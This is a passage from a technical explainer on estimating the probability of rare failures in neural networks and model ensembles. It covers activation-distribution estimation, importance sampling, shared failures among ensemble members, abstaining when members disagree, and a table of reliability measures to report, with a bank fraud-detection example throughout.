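The method attaches a failure detector, itself a neural network, to the end of the network under study. It starts with a probability distribution over the inputs and approximates the distribution of the activations after each layer, for example by a Gaussian with the right mean and covariance. The last distribution gives an estimate of the probability that the detector signals a failure.

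Suppose a failure requires 20 internal features to be active at once, and each is active on 1% of inputs. Multiplying gives a failure probability of 0.01²⁰ = 10⁻⁴⁰, far too small for any sampling method to confirm. But this calculation assumes the features are independent, just as the earlier one assumed the ensemble members were. If one input in a million is of an unusual kind that activates all 20 features together, the true probability is at least 10⁻⁶. The estimate is useful only if the model of the activations includes such correlations.

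According to the proposal, its methods had not yet outperformed importance sampling. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compared the two approaches on small language models at probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, and importance sampling did better.

The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports more success on simple networks with random, untrained weights. Using about as much computation as N plain samples, the method sometimes estimated probabilities 100 times smaller than 1/N with a relative error under 30%. Training can create connections between activations that the method doesn't account for, so the result doesn't carry over to networks in use. The center's update *competing with sampling* describes progress on trained two-layer networks.

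All these experiments on importance sampling, splitting, forecasting and activation models tested single models. Angell and colleagues draw from a random mix of steered models while tuning their method, but they always estimate the failures of one model. Knight and Leveson, and later Ron and colleagues, counted joint failures in ensembles by plain sampling on a million inputs, which is too few to show that a failure rate is below three in a million. Importance sampling over inputs should work for any ensemble the tester can run, provided q covers the members' shared failures. Steering doesn't apply to boosted trees, which have no activations to change.

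### Disagreement as an alarm

An ensemble can also reduce failures in use by abstaining when its members disagree and passing the case to a person. The relevant measures are the share of inputs on which the ensemble abstains and the error rate on the rest.

The earlier difficulty-function example shows how much this depends on shared failures. Each of the five members errs with probability 0.01 on ordinary inputs, and 0.1% of inputs are hard. The ensemble answers only if all five members agree. Errors and abstentions below are shares of all inputs.

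| Each member's error on hard inputs | Errors of the majority vote | Errors with abstention | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.069% | 0.008% | 5.0% |
| 100% | 0.101% | 0.100% | 4.9% |

If each of the five members is wrong on 60% of hard inputs, they rarely all make the same mistake, and abstaining removes 89% of the errors. If every member is always wrong on those inputs, the ensemble does not abstain on them. Nearly all the abstentions are then on ordinary inputs that the vote would have got right, and the error rate among the answered inputs rises slightly, from 0.101% to 0.105%. The bank would also have to check about 49,000 payments a month because of abstentions, compared with 2,840 alarms from the fraud detector.

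Some experiments on shared failures show how often agreement hides a mistake. On some inputs, 18 of Ron and colleagues' 48 programs failed together. If the faulty programs give the same wrong answer on those inputs, disagreement would flag 85% of the wrong majorities in groups of three, because the third program would dissent.

Disagreement between networks misses more mistakes in image classification. Ko and colleagues found that two networks agreed on 60.1% of images from the ten worst classes, but a single network was right on only 49.7%, so the two gave the same wrong answer on at least about 10% of these images.

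An adversary can aim for agreement. The small change that flipped all 100 stumps at once would cause no alarm.

Disagreement among members is also harder to interpret in a boosted ensemble, because a member trained mainly on hard examples may be wrong on an easy payment that the vote gets right. The voting margin accounts for the vote weights, and comparing whole boosted classifiers trained on separate data may give a clearer signal. In either case, the bank should measure the ensemble's error rate on payments where it doesn't abstain. If a test on 3,000 such payments finds no mistakes, the 3/n rule gives an approximate 95% upper confidence bound of 0.1% on that rate.

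### What to report for an ensemble

The table lists a way to measure each target and the members' joint failures. Each limit holds at 95% confidence on its own, so a bank that tests 20 groups separately should expect, on average, up to one of its limits to be too low by chance.

| Quantity to report | Method | Data needed | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error | Count the ensemble's mistakes on a random test set | Labelled inputs from the distribution in use; 3,000 without a mistake for a limit of 0.1% | How often the ensemble errs on this mix of inputs |
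| Worst-group error | Count mistakes separately in each named group | Group labels; 300 inputs from a group without a mistake for a limit of 1% | A limit for the named groups, even if their shares change |
| Tail loss | Average the largest losses, up to a fraction α of the inputs | A cost for each kind of mistake, and enough inputs to put hundreds in the tail | The average loss over the worst fraction α of this distribution |
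| Joint failure | Run all members on the same inputs and record each member's answer | Labelled inputs that no member trained on; 3,000 without a joint failure for a limit of 0.1% | How often the members fail together, without assuming independence |
| Robust error | Exact solvers or certified bounds for trees; adaptive attacks and, where available, certificates for neural networks | Test inputs, a norm, a radius and the changes an adversary can really make | An upper limit from a proof or a lower limit from an attack, for that radius and those inputs |
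| Rare severe failure | Plain tests where affordable; otherwise importance sampling, splitting or forecasting | About 3/p clean tests for a limit of p; otherwise a distribution that covers every failure region, or a score that rises toward failure | A limit from clean tests; otherwise an estimate that can be far too low if a failure mode is missing |
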